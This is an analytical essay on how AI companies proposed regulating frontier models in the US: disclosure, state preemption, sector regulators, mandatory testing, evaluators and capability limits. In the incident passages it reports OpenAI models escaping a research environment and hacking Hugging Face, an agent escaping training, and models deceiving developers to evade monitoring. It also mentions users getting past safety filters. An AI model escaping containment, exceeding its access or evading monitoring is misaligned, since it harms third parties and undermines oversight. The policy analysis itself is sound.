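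One objection is that Anthropic asked government to require what the company was mostly doing already. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a more worrying version of this objection in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, responding to Amodei's article. They agreed that disclosure was urgent but feared a federal law that required only disclosure and stopped states from asking for more. They compared this to facial recognition, where many advocates wanted to ban police use, and Microsoft instead supported a Washington state law with optional audits. Their concern was reasonable, since Amodei wanted a national standard to supersede state disclosure laws. However, the framework that Anthropic published a month later does not mention preemption.

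Reason made the opposite accusation, that Amodei was trying to burden his competitors. It argued that fifty state transparency laws would be onerous, and quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said the leading state proposals also included audits and sometimes criminal penalties. But Mittelsteadt, another of its experts, supported national transparency rules. The accusation does not fit the July framework very well, because startups would be exempt and writing up tests takes little work for a company that has already run them. The companies with the most new work would be large ones that tested little or published little.

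Anthropic answered the first objection by arguing that companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures whenever they like. In December 2025, after California enacted SB 53, which made similar disclosures mandatory, Anthropic wrote that companies could no longer "quietly" abandon these commitments as models improved or competition grew.

Events in 2025 support this argument. In late March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, apparently violating promises it had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). It later published a card that critics found thin, and in August 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing it of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", and in July xAI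 released Grok 4 without disclosing any safety testing (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's proposal would have given Google and xAI a legal deadline for disclosure. It would also have used a statutory definition, rather than OpenAI's own judgment, to decide whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

Anthropic therefore had a good answer on whether companies would publish at all, but a weaker one on what they would publish. Companies could still openly weaken their safety frameworks or keep their boldest promises out of the legal document. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. It said this would let the RSP reflect best practice even where that went beyond the law. Another company could use the same arrangement to make ambitious voluntary promises while committing to very little that a court could enforce.

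### Why Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough

Disclosure lets outsiders compare companies and see which tests a company says it ran, how the results change from one model to the next, and whether the company has relaxed its rules. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. It also found many of the commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept them. This vagueness is a serious problem for a law that relies on punishing false statements, because it is hard to show that a company lied about keeping a promise with no clear meaning.

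A system card also cannot include a capability that the testers missed, and a company that tests its own models has some incentive not to test them too thoroughly. Anthropic accepted this in June 2026, writing that "self-assessment is not enough".

Anthropic had recognized in 2024 that companies might publish weak policies. The difference by 2026, according to Amodei, was that the risks were clear. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form they would take, and disclosure was a way to collect evidence in the meantime. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models could endanger the computer systems of banks and critical infrastructure. Amodei thought that biological risks might soon follow. Publishing test results does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so Anthropic's new framework kept the disclosure duties and added outside evaluators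 and some way to block a release.

Anthropic's July 2025 framework left out cyberattacks, the danger Amodei later emphasized most. This supports his view that lists of risks written in advance tend to miss important ones. But it is also a problem for disclosure laws, because they need a list too. A law copied from the framework would not have required companies to publish the evidence Amodei found most persuasive.

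Amodei worried in June 2026 that policymakers were at least a year behind the technology. The eighteen months Anthropic had given governments to act ended in April 2026, before Congress had passed even a disclosure law. Requiring disclosure first and safety later would have meant Congress passing two laws, the second in time to deal with whatever the disclosures revealed.

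## The case for existing law and one national standard

Licensing and disclosure laws both put new duties on the companies that train AI models. The main alternative is to rely on laws that already govern how people use those models. The regulators who enforce those laws know their own fields, so bank supervisors, for example, understand lending better than the staff of a new AI agency would. Google took roughly this view in 2023. By March 2025, Google, OpenAI and Meta were also warning that separate state laws would slow American AI, and Google and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

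### Google's hub and spokes

Walker (2023), in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, announced Google's plan on May 19, three days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The plan, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave most of the work to existing regulators, who would publish detailed guidance on how their powers applied to AI, update their enforcement, and regularly report any gaps in capacity that made effective oversight difficult.

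Google described the structure more fully in its reply to the Commerce Department's 2023 consultation on AI accountability, where OpenAI repeated its licensing proposal. According to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*, Walker called it a "hub-and-spoke model". The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance but does not regulate. The spokes would be the agencies that regulate individual sectors. Walker argued that AI would affect so many sectors that regulators needed to understand the particulars of each one.

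Google's 2023 plan did include some new law, requiring documentation and expert risk assessments for "high-risk" systems. Companies that did not comply would face penalties after a reasonable chance to fix mistakes. Google also acknowledged that the riskiest uses of AI are often the most valuable, so rules that focus on them may slow the work that would help people most. Companies seldom mention this drawback when they ask for risk-based rules.

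Others in the consultation supported Google's position. *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, objected that a general certification process would treat new AI tools as guilty until proven innocent. In its report on the replies, NTIA listed sector-specific accountability, supported by cross-sector expertise, among the areas of significant agreement. That is close to Google's model, but people who wanted a much stronger hub could also have agreed with it.

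### A stroke detector and a chatbot

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a model that looks for strokes in brain scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates such software as a medical device. Under Google's plan, NIST would advise on how to measure the model's errors, and the FDA would explain how its device rules applied and which international standards the company could follow to show compliance.

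The model would count as high-risk, since a missed stroke can kill. The company would have to document what the model was for, what hospitals should not use it for and what could go wrong. Independent experts, who could work inside the company, would assess the risks, and the company would disclose the results without revealing trade secrets. If the FDA lacked people who understood such models, it would have to report that.

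This would probably work well. The FDA knows what evidence to expect from a diagnostic device and can keep a bad one off the market. In effect, the stroke detector needs a license, and Congress did not have to pass an AI law to create that requirement.

A general chatbot is harder to regulate this way because it has no single use. If a bank uses it to rank loan applicants, lending law applies to the bank. If a hospital adapts it to sort emergency patients, the adapted version might be a medical device. If someone asks it for a recipe, no regulator needs to get involved. The approach works in these cases, and the chatbot's developer doesn't have to prove in advance that every conceivable use is safe.

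But if a user asks the same chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus, no sector regulator is responsible for that conversation. Google's definition of a high-risk system doesn't cover it either, because the definition depends on a system's *intended* uses, and no developer intends its chatbot for making weapons. The 2023 plan therefore included no duty aimed at the main danger OpenAI and Microsoft had in mind when they proposed licensing.

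Google partly filled this gap in its 2025 submission. It proposed that the federal government be able to evaluate frontier models for cyberattack, biological and similar risks, using voluntary tests that the Commerce Department and NIST would develop.

Some businesses that use AI also preferred existing rules. *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, a summary by the news site PYMNTS of replies to the White House in 2025, reported that JPMorgan Chase considered current banking rules well suited to AI. Uber thought laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection already covered most of the risks. But JPMorgan also asked the government to hold non-banks that offer financial services to the same standards, particularly when they use AI to decide who gets credit. Sector rules bind only companies in that sector, and a technology company outside it can use a general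 model to offer much the same service.

### OpenAI's Economic Blueprint

OpenAI initially supported licensing but later came to a similar position. *AI in America*, the Economic Blueprint it published in January 2025, opens by comparing AI to early cars. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag and limited cars to four miles an hour. Lehane, who signed the foreword, argued that such rules stunted the British car industry, while American officials built highways and helped theirs grow.

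OpenAI wanted the federal government to remove obstacles to frontier models, as it once had for cars. Under its proposal, companies could choose to work with national security agencies to design tests, run them on their models and exchange information about threats. In return, they would get relief from state rules on the types of risk those agencies handled. OpenAI still saw a role for states, mainly as places to try out AI in schools, health care and government offices.

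The blueprint contains plenty of advice on what AI companies "should" do, such as labeling AI-generated video and preventing the creation of child sexual abuse material, but very few legal duties. The clearest is a requirement to give public universities meaningful amounts of computing power, which has little to do with safety.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complained that OpenAI requested total preemption of state safety rules and conceded very little in exchange. The complaint about concessions is fair, but "total" slightly overstates the request, because OpenAI tied preemption to risks that federal agencies would handle. Still, the federal testing was optional, so states could have lost their power to regulate a risk without any company having a federal duty to reduce it.

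The history of cars also supports a stricter policy than the one OpenAI drew from it. In 1966 Congress passed a law that requires new cars to meet federal safety standards and generally bars states from setting different ones.

### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Two months later, the companies answered the White House's request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page letter, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is 12 pages long. PYMNTS summarized Microsoft's and Meta's replies, and *America crafts an AI action plan*, a commentary in the technology newsletter Platformer, quoted from Meta's.

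| Company | New duties | State law | Open models | Help for industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No safety duties; voluntary testing | Displace state rules on frontier model security | Support both open and closed models | Loans, purchase commitments, faster permits and government contracts |
| Google | Rules for particular applications, only where clearly necessary | Displace state laws on frontier models; adopt a national approach to privacy | No specific request | Energy, research funding, visas, easier procurement |
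| Microsoft, from PYMNTS | Laws against deepfake fraud | No position in the summary | No position in the summary | Grid upgrades, data-center permits, government data, worker training |
| Meta, from PYMNTS and Platformer | None in either account | Warned that differing state rules raise costs | No restrictions or export controls | Federal use of open models |

Support for preemption extended well beyond these four. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) listed it among the common themes of the industry's replies, and IBM asked for it too.

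OpenAI was ambiguous about how much state law it wanted to displace. It complained of "781 and counting" AI-related bills in the states and offered its federal partnership as relief from them. But when describing the preemption, it mentioned only state rules on frontier model security. Few of the 781 bills can have been about that, and most state bills never become law. The governor of California had vetoed OpenAI's one example, SB 1047, six months earlier.

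OpenAI's offer in return was not new either. Fortune (2025) noted that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already promised under President Biden to let the government test their models. Fortune also wrote that OpenAI did not want federal legislation. That is true of safety rules, but OpenAI needed a federal statute because, as a footnote in its letter acknowledges, only Congress can preempt state law. The statute it described would have limited the states and left companies free to decline the tests.

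OpenAI asked the government to finance data centers through tax credits, loans and commitments to buy computing power. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to give data centers high priority for turbines and transformers. OpenAI asked agencies to approve AI tools faster, and suggested that one criterion for fast approval could be having a model in the top 20 of a recognized evaluation. OpenAI would have met this criterion easily, but a small company with an excellent specialized product might not.

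By 2025, Google had become less willing to accept new duties than it was in 2023. Its earlier plan would have required assessments of high-risk systems and penalized companies that ignored the rules. In 2025 it discussed only how duties should work "to the extent" that a government imposed them, and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It also proposed an international version of the single standard, in which a company would cooperate with its home government on narrow tests of dangerous capabilities and other countries would accept the results without repeating the tests. This would save companies a lot of duplicated work, but other countries would have to trust American tests that are voluntary for American companies.

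Google also proposed a long list of tasks for NIST without asking for money or staff to carry them out, though it did ask for more resources for the bureau that enforces export controls. Fortune reported that the Trump administration's mass firings had hit NIST hard, and NIST cannot give other regulators much help if it cannot hire experts.

Meta devoted most of its submission to open models, the kind it published. It argued that export controls on them would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the standard that other countries build on. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention that researchers had used its open Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

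Microsoft's requests were mostly about infrastructure. Fortune reported that Microsoft wanted more countries to have unlimited access to American AI chips, and better enforcement of the rule that advanced chips go only to data centers the US government has certified as secure. Its 2023 licensing scheme had also included controls on who gets computing power, but the purpose was now to keep chips from China.

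### The argument from competition with China

OpenAI gave the fullest version of this argument. It believed that AGI was near and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. OpenAI took DeepSeek's R1 model, released that January, as evidence that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The Chinese government can quickly direct energy, data and talent to its developers, and it can pressure countries that need money for infrastructure into adopting Chinese AI.

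Under these conditions, OpenAI argued, a state safety law falls mainly on American companies, because a state can enforce it against them much more easily than against a company in China. American developers then lose time to compliance work that their Chinese competitors avoid. If the Chinese models become better as a result, people will use them anyway, including in the state that passed the law. The law will have made nobody safer, and an authoritarian government will have more influence over the technology. OpenAI argued that copyright rules put American companies at a similar disadvantage.

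This is a serious argument against rules that cause long delays, but a weaker one if the delays are short. Neither OpenAI nor Google estimated how long state laws would delay them, though they were more specific about other obstacles. OpenAI wrote that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete and that security approval for selling cloud software to federal agencies takes 12 to 18 months. Google called a possible shortage of new energy supply the core near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. If they were right, state safety laws were probably a small part of what was slowing American AI.

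In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri attacked this whole line of reasoning. His first objection is that AI capabilities spread so fast that no country keeps a lead for long, so a government that drops safety rules gives up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. His second is that deregulation often fails to speed up innovation, because companies and investors like clear rules, and uncertainty about liability can paralyze them. His third is that if each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other, both become less secure, with more dangerous systems and more people who can use AI to build biological weapons or spread propaganda.

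These objections have decent replies. A lead of a few months might be decisive if AI starts to accelerate AI research. The point about clear rules supports the single national standard the companies wanted, rather than fifty different state standards. American restraint does nothing to restrain China unless China agrees to something similar, so the third objection is an argument for a treaty.

Abiri's first objection has held up best. By mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* called the world's leading open-weight model. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) put Chinese models at 90% of the capabilities of an American one, at a lower price. Chinese models came this close before Congress had passed any law on frontier models, so federal safety rules cannot have held the Americans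 back. However, stricter rules might have let China catch up sooner.

The fear of China is also compatible with some kinds of regulation. A Chinese competitor that steals an American model's weights gets years of work at once, so a law requiring good security would help preserve the American lead. And a single federal law would remove the harm that OpenAI attributed to a patchwork of state laws, whether it was demanding or lenient.

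### Where the companies stood in 2026

In 2026 the argument over China turned to open models. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House and members of Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner. More than 200 companies and organizations responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers included Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer SpaceXAI, but not Anthropic.

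The signatories argued that open models let a business control its own data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that they spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. They conceded that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought a ban was the wrong response, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and because relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked the government to provide computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

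They also defended distillation, the use of one model's outputs to help train another, as an ordinary technique. They wrote that targeted laws and contracts should deal with companies that use it to extract value unlawfully from closed models. The subject was delicate because, according to Brookings, US AI companies wanted the US government to regulate distillation by Chinese developers.

The cybersecurity argument is reasonable, but it does not apply well to biological weapons, which the letter never mentions and which take much longer to defend against. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but it is bad policy to wait for a harm to be demonstrated when that harm is an epidemic.

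The letter covers only open weights, so a signature does not show what a company thought about state law or mandatory testing. OpenAI had asked Congress in June to require safety testing, and it could support both that requirement and open models as long as a bad result did not block a release. Google had also moved somewhat from its March 2025 position. Its June 2026 paper suggested a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), and by September it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on a standards body. FARO would be a much stronger hub than NIST, though the companies would pay for it.

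The letter is less informative about the positions of Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. They opposed a ban on open models, but a law could exempt most open models and still require developers to test the most capable ones before publishing their weights. The letter contains general praise for testing but no position on such a requirement.

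## The case for binding federal safety duties

In June 2026, eight days apart, OpenAI and Anthropic each asked Congress to impose a broad set of safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. In 2025, OpenAI had proposed only voluntary tests, and Anthropic had wanted a law that required disclosure and little else. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". According to the business news site Quartz, President Trump had just signed an executive order that asked developers for access to their models before release but did not require it. Both companies therefore asked for more regulation than the administration had chosen.

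### Why voluntary commitments were not enough

Amodei based his case mostly on timing. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new and may be hard to control by the time they are clear. By June 2026 he thought the risk of acting too late was more pressing, because AI can change completely in the several years Congress may need to pass a law.

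Amodei wanted to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power. They could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, an arrangement he called "regulatory markets".

The comparison with aviation helps explain why a government might want such tests, but it is less useful for working out how to run them. FAA engineers know fairly well what makes airplanes crash, and they can watch a manufacturer bend a wing until it breaks. Anthropic admitted that no mature system of independent evaluation yet exists for AI. The FAA's experience is also a warning about delegating the checks. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

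Amodei did not favor regulation everywhere. He worried that drug regulators, who typically spend seven or eight years on a new medicine, would delay treatments that AI helps to discover. He also thought AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, perhaps quite soon, and that governments would then need stricter rules than he was proposing.

OpenAI's argument was more about democracy. It wrote that no single laboratory, company or special interest should decide how fast AI advances. It also noted that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. These resources also matter in practice, because judging whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work requires someone who knows the answer, and that person may not be free to tell a private company. In September, Lehane added that frontier laboratories largely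 set their own rules for managing frontier risks, which he called a fragmented system of private governance. OpenAI applied this argument only in part, because it still wanted the developer to make the final decision on each release.

### The duties side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic both built their proposals on state laws they had supported in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI listed seven minimum requirements and added federal testing, while Anthropic's proposal was closer to a draft statute.

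| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; progress toward recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that could worsen the other three |
| Safety framework | Publish one | Publish and follow one, name a responsible officer, certify compliance every year |
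| Risk reports | Publish transparency reports; no frequency given | Publish a risk report at least every six months, and a system card for each model that is more capable or less protected than earlier ones |
| Outside review | Annual compliance audit, periodic technical assessment and a CAISI test before release | Regular examination by at least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review of the latest risk report |
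| Incident reporting | Report critical incidents involving deployed models; no deadline given | Report four defined kinds of incident within 15 days |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders | Protect the whole development environment, test it with simulated attacks, tell the government what kinds of weakness turn up |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who report severe risks, safety failures, incidents or violations | Protect anyone who reports in good faith; provide anonymous internal channels; ban contracts that restrict reporting |
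| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", not specified | Civil penalties that grow with repeated violations and with global revenue; a ban on false statements |

Anthropic's list of four risks is shorter than OpenAI's and differs from its own 2025 list, adding cyberattacks and dropping chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it chose risks that were severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought the four were good choices but also wanted a catch-all category (*AI #173*, 2026). A catch-all would have covered cyberattacks in 2025, but a developer cannot test for a risk that nobody has named, so letting an agency add risks by regulation might be better. Anthropic expected the list to need changes, but the annual review it proposed covers only which companies the rules bind.

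OpenAI's wording on safeguards is stricter than Anthropic's in one way, because it would directly require companies to "implement appropriate safeguards" and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic would have developers describe their safeguards, and the government could act if the remaining risk was significant. The effect of OpenAI's version would depend on who decides what "appropriate" means, which the blueprint leaves open.

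Anthropic was more demanding about the content of reports. Under its proposal, a company's risk report would describe the threats the company is tracking, match them to what its models can do, and estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Companies could redact secrets, but someone who read only the public version should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who read the full report. A company would not meet this standard if it redacted the main evidence for its conclusion that the risk is low.

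Unlike Anthropic's 2025 plan, both proposals would also protect an employee who reported that a legal safety plan was dangerously weak. However, the list of penalties in Anthropic's framework covers companies that fail to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and does not mention poor security. A company that protected its model weights badly might escape a fine as long as it did not lie about its security.

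Duties on a few American developers would do little about a model that somebody else builds, so in both documents the companies also asked the government to strengthen society's defenses. Anthropic wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, for example, and a national cybersecurity agency able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws. OpenAI wanted more investment in biodefense and tighter export controls on chips.

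### Who checks the developer

OpenAI wanted periodic technical assessments in addition to annual audits and CAISI's tests, because tests at release can miss what happens between releases, when a developer may already be using a stronger model internally. CAISI would certify the assessors and receive their findings. The blueprint does not specify how often the assessments would occur or whether the results would be public.

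In Anthropic's version, the public is the main audience. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and be able to question its staff. The published review would cover how rigorous the report was, whether the redactions were justified, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk. The developer could keep trade secrets and security details out of the review but generally could not suppress criticism.

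Suppose a developer reports that its model adds little to the risk of a biological attack because filters block dangerous questions, but an outside tester finds that a patient user can get around them. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would publish the disagreement without explaining how to bypass the filters. Under OpenAI's plan, the auditor might be satisfied that the company had installed the filters it promised. CAISI could catch the weakness before release, and the developer would then have to publish the finding and its response. If a technical assessor found the weakness after release, CAISI would hear about it, but customers might not.

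In both plans the developer appears to hire its own reviewer, so it has a reason to choose a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of their own mortgage securities and could take their business to another agency. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and offers several remedies:

- Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and would certify their independence.
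- They might have to wait before taking a job with a company they had reviewed.
- Their fees could come from a common fund.
- The government could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

Random assignment and a common fund would remove most of the incentive to be lenient, because an evaluator's business would no longer depend on pleasing developers. But Anthropic only suggested these two measures, and the ones it would require are weaker. An evaluator that owns no shares in a developer may still hope to be hired again. OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify assessors would keep out incompetent ones but would not stop a company from choosing the most lenient of those that qualified.

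Anthropic and OpenAI both assumed that a private evaluation industry would grow with government help. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned this assumption in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup*. Khan argued that a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. Anthropic partly agreed, writing that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluator's job. OpenAI preferred several sources of expertise to a single gatekeeper.

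### Incidents and models that never leave the company

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The reporting duty it had proposed a month earlier covered incidents "involving deployed models", so it probably would not have applied to a break-in during internal research.

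Anthropic's definition does not clearly cover the attack either. It includes stolen or maliciously altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the attack qualified would depend on how much damage it did and exactly how the models escaped, which a company might not know within 15 days.

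OpenAI addressed part of this gap in September. Lehane wrote that if a company's models, during development or evaluation, got past another organization's security without permission and accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or data, the company should have to notify the victim promptly in writing. He also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, defined as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent, and to show that their safeguards worked. But the notice would go to the victim, and OpenAI was still working out which other incidents companies should report to the federal government.

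Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's proposals entirely ignored the development and use of frontier models inside companies, which he considered one of the main ways things go wrong. This is inaccurate, because the six-monthly risk reports would have to cover any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones the company sells. However, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before the next report was due, and nothing in the framework requires a safety check before that use begins.

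According to Lehane, OpenAI required its Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use within the company. He did not ask Congress to require this of everyone.

### Objections to OpenAI's blueprint

Khan's main concern was the order in which the parts would take effect. Congress can displace state laws on the day a bill becomes law, but the government would need years to develop tests and ways to measure recursive self-improvement, and to certify enough assessors. States might therefore lose their safety laws before the federal system works.

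OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses Khan's gap. It proposes that CAISI take on new tasks gradually, as it gains staff and money, and that Congress preempt state laws with the federal framework "in place". The gap disappears if "in place" means in operation, but remains if it means only enacted. Congress could settle the matter by delaying preemption until CAISI has completed a certain number of evaluations.

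Khan also complained about undefined terms. "Severe risk" determines what companies must test for and which employees the law protects, but OpenAI never defines it. Vague terms can delay a law for years. Congress passed an act on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. Anthropic did better by defining a critical incident and referring to California's SB 53 for the meaning of catastrophic risk. That law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

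Mowshowitz was more positive than Khan. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026), he wrote that the blueprint far exceeded his expectations and, with good details, could be the least that someone worried about extinction might accept. But he expected the details to get worse, because the state laws were already compromises and Congress would probably weaken them further. He added that the administration might enforce the result selectively or not at all, and that if Congress then considered the problem solved, the states could no longer fill the gap.

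He also thought that fines of a million dollars would be useless and that even billions might not be enough on their own. The first claim is hard to dispute, since Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, or about a million dollars every eight minutes. Anthropic's idea of scaling penalties to global revenue would help, but the company did not suggest a percentage.

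Some of the blueprint's supporters liked its restraint. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought open testing by a civilian agency was less likely to turn into a licensing system than the classified testing in the president's order.

### Objections to Anthropic's framework

David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. According to Kahn, Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the delays would put the United States behind China. Sacks also accused Amodei of regulatory capture, saying Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow.

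The prediction of queues fits Amodei's comparison with airplanes better than Anthropic's framework. Under the framework, an evaluator would review the latest risk report at regular intervals, and releases would not be required to wait for that review. OpenAI's proposal for a CAISI test before release is more likely to produce a queue, although a statutory deadline would limit the wait.

In August, Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or spending. Those exemptions address the complaint about startups, but Anthropic's rules could still burden its large rivals more than Anthropic itself. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food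 safety rules and that China's laws on labeling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. The comparison with China is only modest evidence, since labeling a video is much easier than proving that a model cannot help build a weapon.

Some critics who are more worried about AI than Amodei said he asked for too little. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, argued in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* (2026) that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. In his view, rules about deployment start too late, and the coalition of democracies that Amodei also proposed would still have to cut corners on safety as it raced to stay ahead. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, complained that Amodei's essay gave loss of control a single throwaway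 line.

In his essay, Amodei partly anticipates this criticism. He writes that stricter rules might become necessary, but that designing them in 2026 would be as premature as designing binding tests was in 2024. This defense is reasonable if the warning signs come early, but weaker if they don't, because he also says that Congress can take years to act.

A third worry was that the government would abuse its new powers. Anthropic proposed consistent treatment of all developers and fast judicial review, but Mowshowitz doubted that any such protection would restrain officials who wanted to act arbitrarily. In June, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) described the administration as "fumbling toward" ever more drastic ways of controlling the industry. The episode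 can also support Anthropic's case, since the administration intervened without such a statute, and having one would at least give a company specific rules to cite in court.

### When development should slow or stop

Most of the June duties concern what a developer must test, report and protect. In September, Lehane wrote in OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open* that governments should establish shared safety standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". He added that developers should slow the growth of capabilities if they could not otherwise meet a standard.

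His main reason was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI was not yet independently producing better generations of itself, and that nobody should pursue this until it was safe. But OpenAI's agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled people several days. As more of the research is automated, new generations of models may arrive faster, and people may have less time to notice that something is wrong.

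Lehane wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, but also proposed that the leading laboratories start on voluntary standards immediately and that other countries adopt compatible ones. Altman made a similar appeal to the UN Security Council that month. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. None of this specified a capability level at which developers should stop, so the September proposal was a request for others to help write a rule.

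On November 30, Altman and Brockman came somewhat closer to a rule in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Constantin reported that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

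OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the correct words in a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one tenth would score 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Perplexity takes little computation, and it remains useful after models can answer nearly every exam question correctly.

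Perplexity is less suitable for a limit "relative to people". Language models were better than people at predicting the next word by 2022, so they would already have passed a limit based on comparing the two scores directly. Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. Developers can train a model to use tools and pursue long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to break into a network. A regulator would still need the separate tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that both companies proposed in June.

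In a 2026 commentary, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is harsh but partly fair. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards would be a real constraint if somebody enforced it. But as Constantin noted, the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't.

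OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It wanted common limits so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind. An agreement without inspectors or penalties would not protect those laboratories, because a competitor that ignored the limits could overtake them.

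## Whether a government tester may stop a release

The June 2026 proposals were fairly clear about who should make the final decision on a release, unlike OpenAI's November limits. OpenAI wanted the developer to decide, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to intervene. Both companies wanted the government to become better at testing, so they mainly disagreed about what should happen after a tester finds something dangerous.

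### What Anthropic asked for before 2026

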